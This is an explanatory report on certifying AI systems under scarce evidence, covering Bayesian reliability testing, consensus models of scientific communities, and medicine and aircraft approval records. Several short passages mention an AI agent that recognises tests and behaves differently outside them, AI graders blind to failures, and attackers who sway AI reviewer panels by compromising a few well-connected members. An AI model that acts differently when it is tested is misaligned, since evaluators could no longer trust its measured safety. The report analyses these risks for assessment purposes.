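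The choice of prior is also a source of error. Ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete probability distribution, and an assessor may pick one for its mathematical convenience. When a test contains no failures, the details of that choice can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem because it requires only a partial prior. In the version that Zhao and colleagues describe, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a demanding engineering goal, ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method reports the result from the most pessimistic one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) also defines the method as taking the worst case over every prior consistent with the evidence.

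For a test without failures, the most pessimistic prior has only two possibilities. With probability θ the failure rate is exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. Otherwise it is just above p, the highest acceptable rate, so that the system is unacceptable but as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable one. After n clean trials, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

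θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

Solving this for n shows how much testing the prior saves. In the table, p is one failure in a million tasks, ε is one in 100 million, and the required final confidence is 95%.

| Confidence before testing that the system meets the stricter goal | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |
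| 95% | None |

An assessor who is 90% confident in a system's safety before testing needs about a quarter of the testing that the rule of three requires. For self-driving cars, being 90% confident beforehand that they meet a goal a hundred times better than the human rate would reduce the required testing from 275 million miles to about 69 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly finds that fairly high prior confidence could make the mileage feasible. For a target of one failure per billion hours, however, even a quarter of the testing would take about 86,000 years.

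A single failure during the test weakens a safety claim much more here than under the rule of three. The most pessimistic prior is then one under which a system that meets the goal would hardly ever fail, so the failure is strong evidence that this system does not meet it. To limit this effect, Zhao and colleagues also have the assessor state the lowest failure rate that the technology could plausibly achieve.

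At 95% prior confidence the assessor needs no testing, so the safety claim rests entirely on the evidence behind that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that passed similar checks, and finding what fraction of them proved free of dangerous faults after long use. Evidence about simple safety equipment, such as a monitor that stops a car, can also contribute, because engineers can verify it by established methods.

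A development method's track record rarely justifies much confidence in the next product. If the method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore justify about 92% confidence. This figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of resemblance for software.

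A regulator cannot take θ for the grid controller from its proof of safety, because the proof is only as trustworthy as the world model. The relevant evidence would be a record of the faults engineers found in AI-written world models after years of use, but such models are too new to have one. The record is poor even for older methods. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property of software turned out to be false.

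### Three million tasks in three days

Parallel testing makes some AI safety claims look easy to establish. Suppose a developer wants to show that an AI agent that maintains companies' computer systems has fewer than one serious failure per million tasks, where a serious failure means destroying data that nobody can restore. By the rule of three, this takes about 3 million tasks without a serious failure. If 10,000 copies of the agent each do 100 tasks a day, they finish in three days.

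This is an advantage over cars and aircraft. If the tasks are a random sample of the agent's future work and someone can reliably recognise a failure, three days of testing are enough for this claim, except for failures that the test had little or no chance of producing.

**Slow failures.** The copies have run for a combined 82 years, but none has run for more than three days. Suppose the agent keeps notes from one task to the next, and after four months a mistaken early note leads it to erase the only good backup. No number of three-day runs will show this failure. Each trial has to be one copy running for several months, so 10,000 copies that each run for six months without a failure support a bound of 3 failures per 10,000 six-month runs. Running more copies would lower the bound, but the test would still take six months.

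If the danger depends only on how many tasks a copy has done, the developer can run the tasks back to back. At five minutes each, the 18,000 tasks a copy would normally do in six months take about two months. This does not make failures that depend on the calendar happen sooner, such as those that follow an expired security certificate or the departure of the one employee who knew the notes were wrong.

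**Changed conditions of use.** Littlewood and Strigini point out that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that engineers have no general way to convert it to another. Suppose one test task in a thousand involves moving a database. The test then includes 3,000 such tasks, and if all succeed, the bound for them is one failure in a thousand. If these tasks make up a tenth of a customer's work, the customer can rely only on a bound of about one failure in 10,000 tasks, which is a hundred times weaker than the advertised claim. The claim may also fail to hold in real work if the agent can recognise a test and behaves differently outside it.

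**Adaptive adversaries.** An attacker searches for inputs that make the agent fail rather than choosing them at random. If one input in 100 million causes the agent to destroy data, the test has about a 3% chance of including one. An attacker who finds such an input can use it repeatedly against every company that runs the agent. The developer can hire people to attack the agent before release, but if they fail to break it, the developer can't calculate a failure rate per million tasks from that result, and later attackers will have better methods.

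Running identical copies of an agent does not invalidate the statistics as long as the tasks are independent. But a developer who needs 3 million tasks quickly may generate them from templates. If there are 30,000 templates with 100 variants each, and the agent handles all the variants of a template in the same way, the test amounts to only 30,000 trials, and the bound is one failure in 10,000.

An outside event can also make all the copies fail together. For example, a cloud service might return corrupted data on one day in a thousand, and every copy would act on it. A three-day test would have about a 0.3% chance of including such a day, when a million tasks would go wrong together. Independent failures at the same average rate would be easier to survive, since staff could deal with them one at a time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao,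 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests whose results may be linked, but the assessor must then also state a prior confidence about the links.

Someone also has to check each of the 3 million tasks for serious failures. At five minutes a task, human reviewers would need 250,000 hours, or about 140 working years, so the developer will probably use AI graders. If the graders miss half the serious failures at random, the bound doubles. If they never detect one kind of failure, perhaps because they share the agent's blind spots, the test provides no bound for that kind.

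Poor records cause similar problems. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record when a car's safety monitor was wrong but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. When the monitor brakes and nothing happens, an analyst must also work out what would have happened without braking to know whether it was necessary.

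### When a new version resets the count

All these calculations assume that the system does not change. Strigini noted in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes that neither the car nor the way it is used changes. Retraining an AI model may change its behaviour on any task, including tasks that the old version always did correctly.

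Even a small repair can do this. Littlewood and Strigini warn that fixing one fault may introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new one could be. In some large programs with a long history of fixes, the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. A strict assessor would therefore start counting again with every version. The developer can repeat the 3-million-task test in three days, but if it replaces its model every two months, no version will complete the six-month run.

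Assessors can sometimes reuse earlier evidence when the AI model changes. The clearest case is evidence about an unchanged part of the system that limits harm whatever the model does. For example, if the maintenance agent cannot access a separate set of backups, earlier tests showing that those backups work remain useful. Zhao and colleagues make a similar argument for a car's safety equipment, but caution that a new driving system may make new mistakes that the equipment was not designed to handle.

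The assessor may also have grounds for thinking that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose that, after the old version's long service, the assessor is 95% confident that it met the strict goal of one failure in 100 million tasks, and 90% confident that the new version is at least as reliable. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 15% (5% + 10%), so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the new version meets the goal. Using 85% as θ in the formula above reduces the number of clean tasks needed from 3 million to about 1.2 million.

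The 90% needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini thought that stepwise improvement could build trust only when each change is small and engineers understand how the changed part affects everything else. A retrained neural network seldom meets both conditions. Zhao and colleagues also reject safety claims based only on extrapolating the decline in how often human drivers have to take over from a self-driving car, because the latest update may break the trend.

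Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues for releasing self-driving cars in stages. A small fleet limits the possible harm, and its safe operation provides evidence for releasing a larger one. For the maintenance agent, a few customers could run a new version for six months, but everyone else would have to accept staying on the old one during that time.

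## Whether faster agreement is less reliable: models of scientific communities

A regulator who cannot collect enough test results may have to rely on expert opinion. If AI reviewers agree within hours that a world model is sound, the regulator needs to know whether their agreement is as reliable as a consensus that took human researchers ten years to reach. Philosophers have described what makes agreement good evidence, and some have simulated communities of scientists to see whether those that agree quickly are wrong more often.

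### What makes agreement evidence

Researchers can agree for reasons that have little to do with the truth, such as a shared bias or a common opponent. In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), Boaz Miller argued that outsiders should trust a consensus if knowledge is the best explanation for it, which is probably the case when three conditions hold. First, the researchers mean the same things by their terms and share basic standards of evidence, so their agreement is real. Second, several different kinds of evidence appear to support the claim. Third, the researchers are socially diverse. If some work for companies and others for public bodies, for example, a single interest is unlikely to explain why they all agree.

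Helen Longino focused more on how a community treats its critics. In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) she set out four requirements: recognised places to publish criticism, members who change their views in response to it, public standards that critics can appeal to, and enough equality that nobody wins an argument through power alone. In her account, criticism matters because researchers cannot easily see the assumptions they all share.

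Naomi Oreskes built on Longino's work in *Why Trust Science?* (2019). One of her examples is Edward Clarke, a Harvard physician who claimed in 1873 that higher education damaged women's fertility by diverting energy from their reproductive organs. He relied on seven patients, while Mary Putnam Jacobi, one of the few women then practising medicine in America, collected data from more than two hundred women and found no evidence that they needed the rest he prescribed. How much diversity helps may depend on the group. Huang, in *Landscapes and Bandits*, found in a simulation that demographic diversity helps most when members otherwise approach problems in the same way.

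| Condition | Does it need time? |
|---|---|
| Shared terms and public standards (Miller, Longino) | Hardly any. A regulator can write them down before the review begins. |
| Several kinds of evidence (Miller) | It depends on the evidence. Calculations and old records are available at once, but field data may take years. |
| Diverse researchers (Miller, Oreskes) | Not in itself. Someone has to find reviewers who differ in ways that affect their mistakes. |
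| Places for criticism, and equality among critics (Longino) | Only to set up. |
| Changing views in response to criticism (Longino) | Some. Critics have to find a flaw and others have to answer them, which may take an afternoon or a new experiment. |

Most of these conditions depend more on independence than on elapsed time. Time helps indirectly, because over several decades a field acquires new instruments and new members who had no part in the original work. This happens without anyone planning it, but a regulator who wants the same independence in a week has to arrange it.

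### Agreement that adds no evidence

People who hear one another's conclusions can lose their independence even when they all reason well. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, gives the example of a bag of mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns privately drawing three marbles and announcing which colour they think is more common, so later people hear the earlier announcements.

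Suppose the fourth person draws two blue marbles and one red, after three announcements of red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which is enough to cancel the fourth person's own evidence. The second announcement adds a little more evidence for red, and the third adds hardly any, because by then almost any draw would have led to the same announcement. The fourth person therefore says red, and so does everyone who follows. A thousand people may agree on red because of one or two people's draws, even if most of the marbles they all drew were blue.

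Economists call this an information cascade, and laboratory experiments largely confirm that groups waste information this way. Some subjects ignore the crowd and announce what they drew, which helps the people after them. A group could avoid the problem entirely by showing its marbles instead of announcing a colour. AI reviewers could similarly share their evidence, or at least record their verdicts before reading anyone else's.

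### Zollman's model

Even a group that shares all its evidence can reach the wrong conclusion, because its members' beliefs affect which evidence they collect next. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) begins with four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with a familiar one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one.

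The new treatment really is better, but both trials happen to go slightly against it. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Bayes' theorem says how far the researchers should change their minds:

odds afterwards = odds before × (0.4 / 0.6) for each such result

The most optimistic researcher began with a probability of 0.66 that the new treatment is better. After both results, her probability falls to 0.46, and the other three researchers' are lower still. All four now use the old treatment, so they get no more evidence about the new one and never discover their mistake. If she had seen only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56, and she would have run another trial of the new treatment. Two such unlucky results occur together 16% of the time.

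The full model, which Zollman took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, repeats this process with larger groups:

1. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better.
2. Those whose belief is above 0.5 try the new treatment on a batch of 1,000 patients. The rest use the old one.
3. Each researcher sees their own results and those of their neighbours in a communication network, and updates by Bayes' theorem.
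4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until everyone has abandoned the new treatment or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

In the standard version, the old treatment works half the time and the new one 50.1% of the time. The researchers know that the new treatment's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%, but not which. After s successes in n trials, Bayes' theorem multiplies a researcher's odds by

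(0.501 / 0.499)^(2s − n)

If 490 of 1,000 trials succeed, the likelihood ratio is about 0.92, enough to reduce a belief of 0.51 to 0.49. About a quarter of batches are at least this bad, even though the new treatment is better.

Zollman compared three networks. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring and see only the results of the person on either side. A wheel is a cycle in which one researcher is also in contact with everyone else. In a complete network, everyone sees all the results. In 10,000 simulations for each group size, researchers in the cycle found the better treatment most often. Those in the complete network were the fastest but found it least often.

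He then tested every possible network of three to six researchers. In groups of six, the proportion of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common measure of network shape, and networks with fewer links succeeded more often. Success rates were all between about 80% and 90%, but the slowest networks took several times as long as the fastest. After a disappointing round, about four times as many researchers changed treatment in the complete network as in the most reliable one. When only one researcher was still using the new treatment, that researcher was almost three times as likely to give it up in the next round in the complete network as in the most reliable one.

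The only lasting mistake the groups can make is to abandon the better treatment. If the new treatment is worse, its users keep collecting evidence against it until they give it up. Safety regulators usually worry more about the opposite mistake, approving something dangerous, and the model does not show that fast groups make it more often.

It does show how reviewers might stop looking for a danger too early. Suppose reviewers of the grid controller's world model suspect that home solar inverters disconnect when the voltage drops. The first few logs they check happen to contain no such event. If they all see this result and turn to other concerns, no one collects the evidence that would confirm their suspicion. A reviewer who had not heard about the early logs might have kept checking.

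### When a sparse network stops helping

Zollman had written that the order of the three networks would stay the same whatever success rates he chose. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) repeated his simulations with many other settings and found that the cycle's advantage often disappeared. With ten researchers and batches of 1,000 patients, the advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time. At 52.5% and above, they detected no advantage. They never saw the complete network do better, so the cycle may still have a tiny advantage.

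This is because batches of 1,000 patients are misleading less often as the difference between the treatments grows, and sharing misleading results does little harm when they are rare. If the new treatment works 50.1% of the time, it will succeed with fewer than half the patients in about 46% of batches. The share falls to about 25% of batches if the treatment works 51% of the time, and to about 5% if it works 52.5% of the time.

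Isolation also improved accuracy less in larger groups and slowed them down more. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12% of simulations, and the cycle found it in all of them. The cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. Smaller batches increased the cycle's accuracy advantage, because researchers who update after every few patients see more short runs of bad luck. AI reviewers that share each interim result immediately could have the same problem.

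Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that sparse communication helps only when a group has few members or little data, or when the options are hard to tell apart. They were unsure how often real scientific communities meet these conditions, because the models leave out so much. Systems that rarely fail are hard to tell apart, because most short tests will find no failures in any of them.

Even for hard problems, withholding results is a strange remedy, because it deprives people of data when they most need it. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest two alternatives. Some researchers can keep exploring an option that looks unpromising, or the community can wait to decide until it has a minimum amount of data. They cite a 2016 paper by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which groups whose members often tried both options did better with more communication. They also cite simulations by Bennett Holman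 and Justin Bruner, in which well-connected groups were better at resisting biased agents who tried to win over the other members.

Later work has kept the more general idea that a group should not give up its differences too soon. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that stubborn initial beliefs could protect a good option as effectively as limited information could. His historical example was the search for the cause of stomach ulcers, in which Palmer's failure to find bacteria discouraged others from looking. But when he combined stubbornness with limited information, the simulated scientists never agreed. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that measures to preserve variety can do harm if they stop a community from settling quickly on a successful theory. A regulator with a deadline would get little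 help from a group that agrees too late or never agrees.

### Pooling before deciding

A simpler calculation, separate from Zollman's model, shows that a group can be quick without being hasty. Suppose a new option succeeds 60% of the time and its rival is known to succeed 50% of the time. A research group tries the new option ten times and rejects it if it succeeds in fewer than half the trials. The probability of this mistake is

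Σ C(10, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 4

which is about 17%. Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to get k successes in ten trials.

Now suppose ten groups each run ten trials at the same time. There is an 84% chance that at least one group will see fewer than five successes. If everyone follows whichever group reports first, the chance of rejecting the better option is still 17%. If they wait for all ten groups to finish and pool the 100 trials, the chance falls to about 1.7%. Because the groups work in parallel, this takes hardly any longer than following the first report.

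Pooling works here because each group's bad luck is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that all ten groups use the same faulty test, which records a quarter of the new option's successes as failures. The option then appears to succeed only 45% of the time. A group running ten trials would reject the better option about half the time. Pooling 100 trials raises the chance of rejecting it to about 82%, and pooling 1,000 raises it to over 99.9%. With a common-cause error like this, a larger study only makes the researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

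In Zollman's model, the data can mislead by chance but are not biased, so a group that keeps collecting them will tend towards the truth. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) describes a simulation that separates a theory's actual success from its perceived success, which is measured against the data that scientists have collected. The grid controller's 36 billion simulated decisions would show only perceived success if the simulator contained the inverter mistake.

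### Tests with people and AI agents

Experiments with people have given mixed results. According to Rosenstock and colleagues, Mason, Jones and Goldstone found in 2008 that less connected groups seemed to do better on harder search problems. In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of sixteen people search a map for the place with the highest payoff. Each person could see the choices and payoffs of three others. Groups in which information had fewer steps to travel scored higher, although Zollman lists this experiment among those in which limited information can help. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reanalysed data from 29 of the original sessions and found a difference in the same direction, but the evidence is fairly weak because there were only eight networks to compare.

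He and colleagues also gave the task to sixteen copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model, in what appears to be the closest test of these ideas with AI agents. The copies had 15 rounds to search a grid of about 10,000 cells. In almost every game, all sixteen started in the exact centre, so they learned little more from the first round than one copy could have learned alone. By the end, they had found the highest peak or come very close to it in 25–54% of games, depending on the difficulty of the map.

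He and colleagues then added one sentence telling the agents to choose their first cell at random. The success rate rose to 62–76%, and average payoffs rose by 9.4 points out of 100. The choice of network made a difference of less than three points. With random starts, the agents did better when information had fewer steps to travel, as people had done.

The AI agents also copied more than people did, and with less judgement. In the random-start version, 86% of the agents' choices were at or near a cell that a neighbour had just chosen, compared with 54% of people's choices. People who copied more tended to earn more, but this tendency was much weaker among the AI agents.

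These results do not contradict Zollman's. Every agent had three neighbours in all eight networks, so He and colleagues varied the distance information had to travel, while Zollman varied the number of links. Each cell also gave the same payoff every time, so there were no unlucky results to spread. The experiment used a single model, and another model might not start in the centre.

Other researchers have studied AI agents that exchange opinions without collecting any evidence. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small language models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing from another agent, then used the measured rules to simulate groups of 10,000. With four of the eight models, the groups became confident of false claims whatever network they used. Each exchange moved the average confidence slightly upwards. If b is the average shift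 per round and m(0) the starting average, the average after T rounds is

m(T) = min{1, m(0) + Tb}

If a group's confidence in a falsehood starts at 30% and rises by one percentage point per round, it reaches 100% after 70 rounds. Running the rounds faster would only make the group certain of the falsehood sooner. The largest of these models had about nine billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently.

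*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) found that the network did matter when simulated agents had to agree on which of two words to use. Three of the four language models agreed faster in denser networks. Neither word was correct, so the study could not test whether faster agreement was less accurate, but it did test how easily a stubborn minority could overturn an established choice. In the network with the most unequal connections, a minority of 3% was typically enough if its members held the best-connected positions, compared with 16% if they were placed at random. An attacker might therefore be able to influence a large panel of AI reviewers by compromising only a few well-connected ones.

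Communication may be more useful for generating ideas. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, a 2025 study of cancer data, evaluators rated the findings of AI agents that communicated as more novel and higher in quality than those of agents working separately. Nobody had yet tested the findings in experiments, so the ratings do not show whether communication made the agents right more often.

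Individual AI agents can also settle too early without a group's influence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found that their research agents often committed to an approach before exploring enough alternatives. The researchers required at least 48 hours of exploration, much like the minimum amount of data that Rosenstock and colleagues recommend, but let another AI agent waive the requirement. The research agents still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly.

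### Rounds and calendar time

Zollman measured speed in rounds of experiments, and AI can shorten a round without putting more researchers in contact. If a round takes a minute of computing, a ring of 100 AI researchers could complete the 1,977 rounds in about a day and a half. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) makes a similar argument, that AI communities can easily explore rival approaches in parallel where human researchers would need years. But if each round requires a year of observing real equipment, the ring would need nearly 2,000 years and the complete network 20. AI therefore makes it easier to limit contact between researchers when checks are slow because of the labour involved, but helps much less when they require long observation.

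AI researchers may also be less separate than their network suggests. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) models scientists who consult a shared AI tool that gives each of them the methods of whoever is currently doing best. Scientists who have never spoken to one another can then adopt the same method.

Copies of one AI model may hold the same opinions before they communicate. In Zollman's model, no one ever tries the new treatment if every researcher initially gives it less than a 0.5 probability of being better. The chance of this is about one in a thousand for ten researchers with independent starting beliefs, but one in two for ten copies of an AI model that share one random starting belief. Changing who communicates with whom can't alter the one-in-two chance.

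## Certifying before the science is settled: the record in medicines and aircraft

Regulators routinely approve medicines and aircraft before there is any scientific consensus about them. Researchers and accident investigators have recorded how often these approvals needed correcting and how long the corrections took.

### Safety warnings after drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally asks for at least two well-controlled trials before approving a drug, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. Most of these trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, Medical Xpress reports in *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). If none of 1,000 patients has a given side effect, the rule of three excludes only rates above about one in 333. A six-month trial also cannot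 detect harm that begins in the second year.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) covers all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, with follow-up until February 2017. It counts withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications. Of these drugs, 71 (32%) had at least one such event, and the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

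Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so the events do not mean that the FDA was wrong to approve a third of new drugs. A boxed warning may tell doctors to avoid the drug in some patients or monitor them more closely, and the drug can remain useful to everyone else. But drugs without an event may have harmed people in ways nobody noticed.

Drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on incomplete evidence of benefit, had later safety events at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.21, so the true difference could be slight or large. Drugs the FDA approved close to its decision deadline had 1.9 times the rate of other drugs. But drugs it reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate.

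A short review is therefore not in itself a bad sign. Reviewers may finish early when the evidence is clear and take until the deadline when it is not. The deadline may also make them hurry. Downing and colleagues found an association and could not separate these explanations, but either way a regulator should worry more about an approval made close to the deadline than about an early one.

How long a side effect stays hidden also depends on how unusual it is. Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which went on sale in the United States in 1999, increased the risk of heart attacks. These were already common among the older people who took it, so doctors had little reason to blame the drug when a patient had one. A trial in 2000 found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with another painkiller, naproxen, but Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The company withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after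 a placebo-controlled trial showed that the risk of heart attacks and strokes rose after about 18 months of use.

### Provisional approval of cancer drugs

Accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992, lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease before trials have confirmed that it benefits patients. The drug must change a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. Doctors can see a tumour shrink within months, but may have to wait years to learn whether patients live longer. After approval, the company must run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one, and if it fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

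Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined what happened to these approvals. The table compares their results with those of *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* and *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. The cancer studies count each use of a drug separately, because the FDA may approve one drug for several cancers.

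| Accelerated approvals studied | Converted to regular approval | Withdrawn | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 cancer uses, approved 2013–2017 (Liu and colleagues) | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| 90 cancer uses, approved 2012–2020 (*Costs and benefits*) | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| All diseases, 1992–2021 (*Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance*) | 50% | 12% | About 38% |

The unresolved share is smallest in the first row because every approval there had at least five years to be resolved. Even so, seven of the 46 were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

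Conversion does not always mean that the drug helps patients live longer or better. Of the 29 uses that the FDA converted in the study by Liu and colleagues, seven had shown gains in both survival and quality of life, seven in survival only, and six in quality of life only, according to RAPS (2024), a society of regulatory professionals. The FDA converted the other nine without evidence of either, so only 20 of the original 46 uses (43%) had shown at least one of these benefits. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, 27 of 90 uses had evidence of longer survival, 30 had none, and the answer was unknown for 33.

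Some of the drugs without a survival benefit may still work. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which makes the two groups' survival more alike. But *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* notes the concern that many confirmatory trials again measure a surrogate, so they may not answer the question the first trial left open. It also describes what patients would have lost without early approval, including early use of pembrolizumab, now an essential treatment for advanced melanoma.

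Over the period that Liu and colleagues studied, the typical time to withdrawal for fast-tracked cancer drugs fell from 9.9 years to 3.6, according to Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024), though the time to full approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* looked at 23 withdrawn US approvals that had rested on trials with no comparison group. These approvals lasted five years on average, and the longest lasted just over ten.

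Companies have little commercial reason to hurry a trial that could take their drug off the market. The same comparison found that 18 of 67 US cancer drugs awaiting confirmation had passed the deadline for their trials. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* studied 102 converted approvals and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to complete their trials soonest. A regulator could therefore treat a missed deadline as weak evidence against a product rather than a reason to wait longer.

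These drugs also cause side effects that the first trials miss. Of 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020, 36 (69%) later had some safety action, after a median of 2.2 years, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 32% in Downing and colleagues' study because it includes ordinary additions to the label. At most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) later had a boxed warning, safety communication or withdrawal, over a shorter period than in Downing and colleagues' study.

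### How COVID-19 vaccines reached approval in eleven months

COVID-19 vaccine development shows which parts of an approval can be shortened when money hardly matters. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop in the 1960s. Scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and on 11 December the FDA authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech for emergency use.

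| Part of the work | What happened in 2020 | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Scientists built on years of research into mRNA (the genetic material in two of the vaccines) and related coronaviruses | Most of it, because the slow work came earlier |
| Trial phases | Companies started larger trials before they had finished the smaller ones | Many months |
| Manufacturing | Governments ordered doses and paid for factories before the results | Many months |
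| Regulatory review | Regulators read data as they arrived and gave the vaccines priority | Several months |
| Interval between doses | Three weeks for Pfizer's vaccine and four for Moderna's | None |
| Infections among volunteers | Companies recruited tens of thousands of people while the virus was spreading fast | Some, partly by luck |
| Follow-up for side effects | The FDA asked for a median of at least two months after the last dose | The FDA accepted less evidence |

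Overlapping the stages was expensive because a factory could make millions of doses of a vaccine that then failed. Governments accepted much of that risk. In July 2020, the US government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine if the FDA authorised it, and it paid for much of Moderna's development directly.

In Pfizer's main trial, half of the roughly 43,500 participants received the vaccine and half received a placebo. The main analysis counted 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group, so vaccination reduced the risk by about 95% (1 − 8/162). Researchers needed only 170 cases to show this, and they had them within months because the virus was spreading fast. The FDA chose two months of follow-up because side effects of earlier vaccines had usually begun within six weeks.

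By the rule of three, if none of the trial's roughly 22,000 vaccinated people had a particular side effect, the trial could rule out a rate above about one in 7,000. For any small group among them, it could rule out only much higher rates. By the spring of 2021, Israeli officials were investigating cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men who had recently had their second dose of Pfizer's vaccine. American doctors reported the same pattern. The FDA added a warning to both mRNA vaccines in June, six months after authorisation, when Americans had received nearly 300 million doses. In later US data, the rate among boys of 16 and 17 was about one reported case per 9,400 second doses of Pfizer's vaccine. Most patients recovered.

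Doctors noticed another side effect sooner, although it was much rarer. In March 2021, several European countries reported blood clots in people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine. The clots were often in the veins that drain the brain, and the patients also had few platelets, the blood cells that help clots to form. This combination was so unusual that a handful of cases was enough to raise suspicion. The European Medicines Agency added it to the list of side effects on 7 April, about ten weeks after the EU authorised the vaccine.

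A week later, US authorities paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which used similar technology, after six such cases in 6.8 million doses. They resumed vaccination after ten days with a warning, and restricted the vaccine in 2022. By then the known rate was about three cases per million doses. At that rate, a trial would have had to vaccinate about 930,000 people for a 95% chance of including one case. Johnson & Johnson's trial vaccinated about 22,000 and happened to include one. The company paused the trial over it in October 2020, but nobody could establish the cause from a single case.

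Surveillance found these side effects within months because millions of people were vaccinated within weeks and the effects appeared soon after a dose. Heart attacks from a drug like Vioxx would have been much harder to find. Waiting would not have revealed the clots without mass vaccination, and many more people would have died. In January 2021, COVID-19 was killing about 3,000 Americans a day.

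### The Boeing 737 MAX

The vaccine trials missed harms too rare for them to detect, but the manufacturer of the 737 MAX had much of the relevant evidence before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines one crashed in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board both aircraft.

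Both crashes involved flight-control software called MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up when the wing already met the air at a steep angle. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor to measure the angle. If pilots countered the movement but the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. On both flights the sensor's reading was wrong, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

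The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, examined Boeing's safety analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had made four assumptions about what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake:

- Pilots would readily notice the movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
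- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

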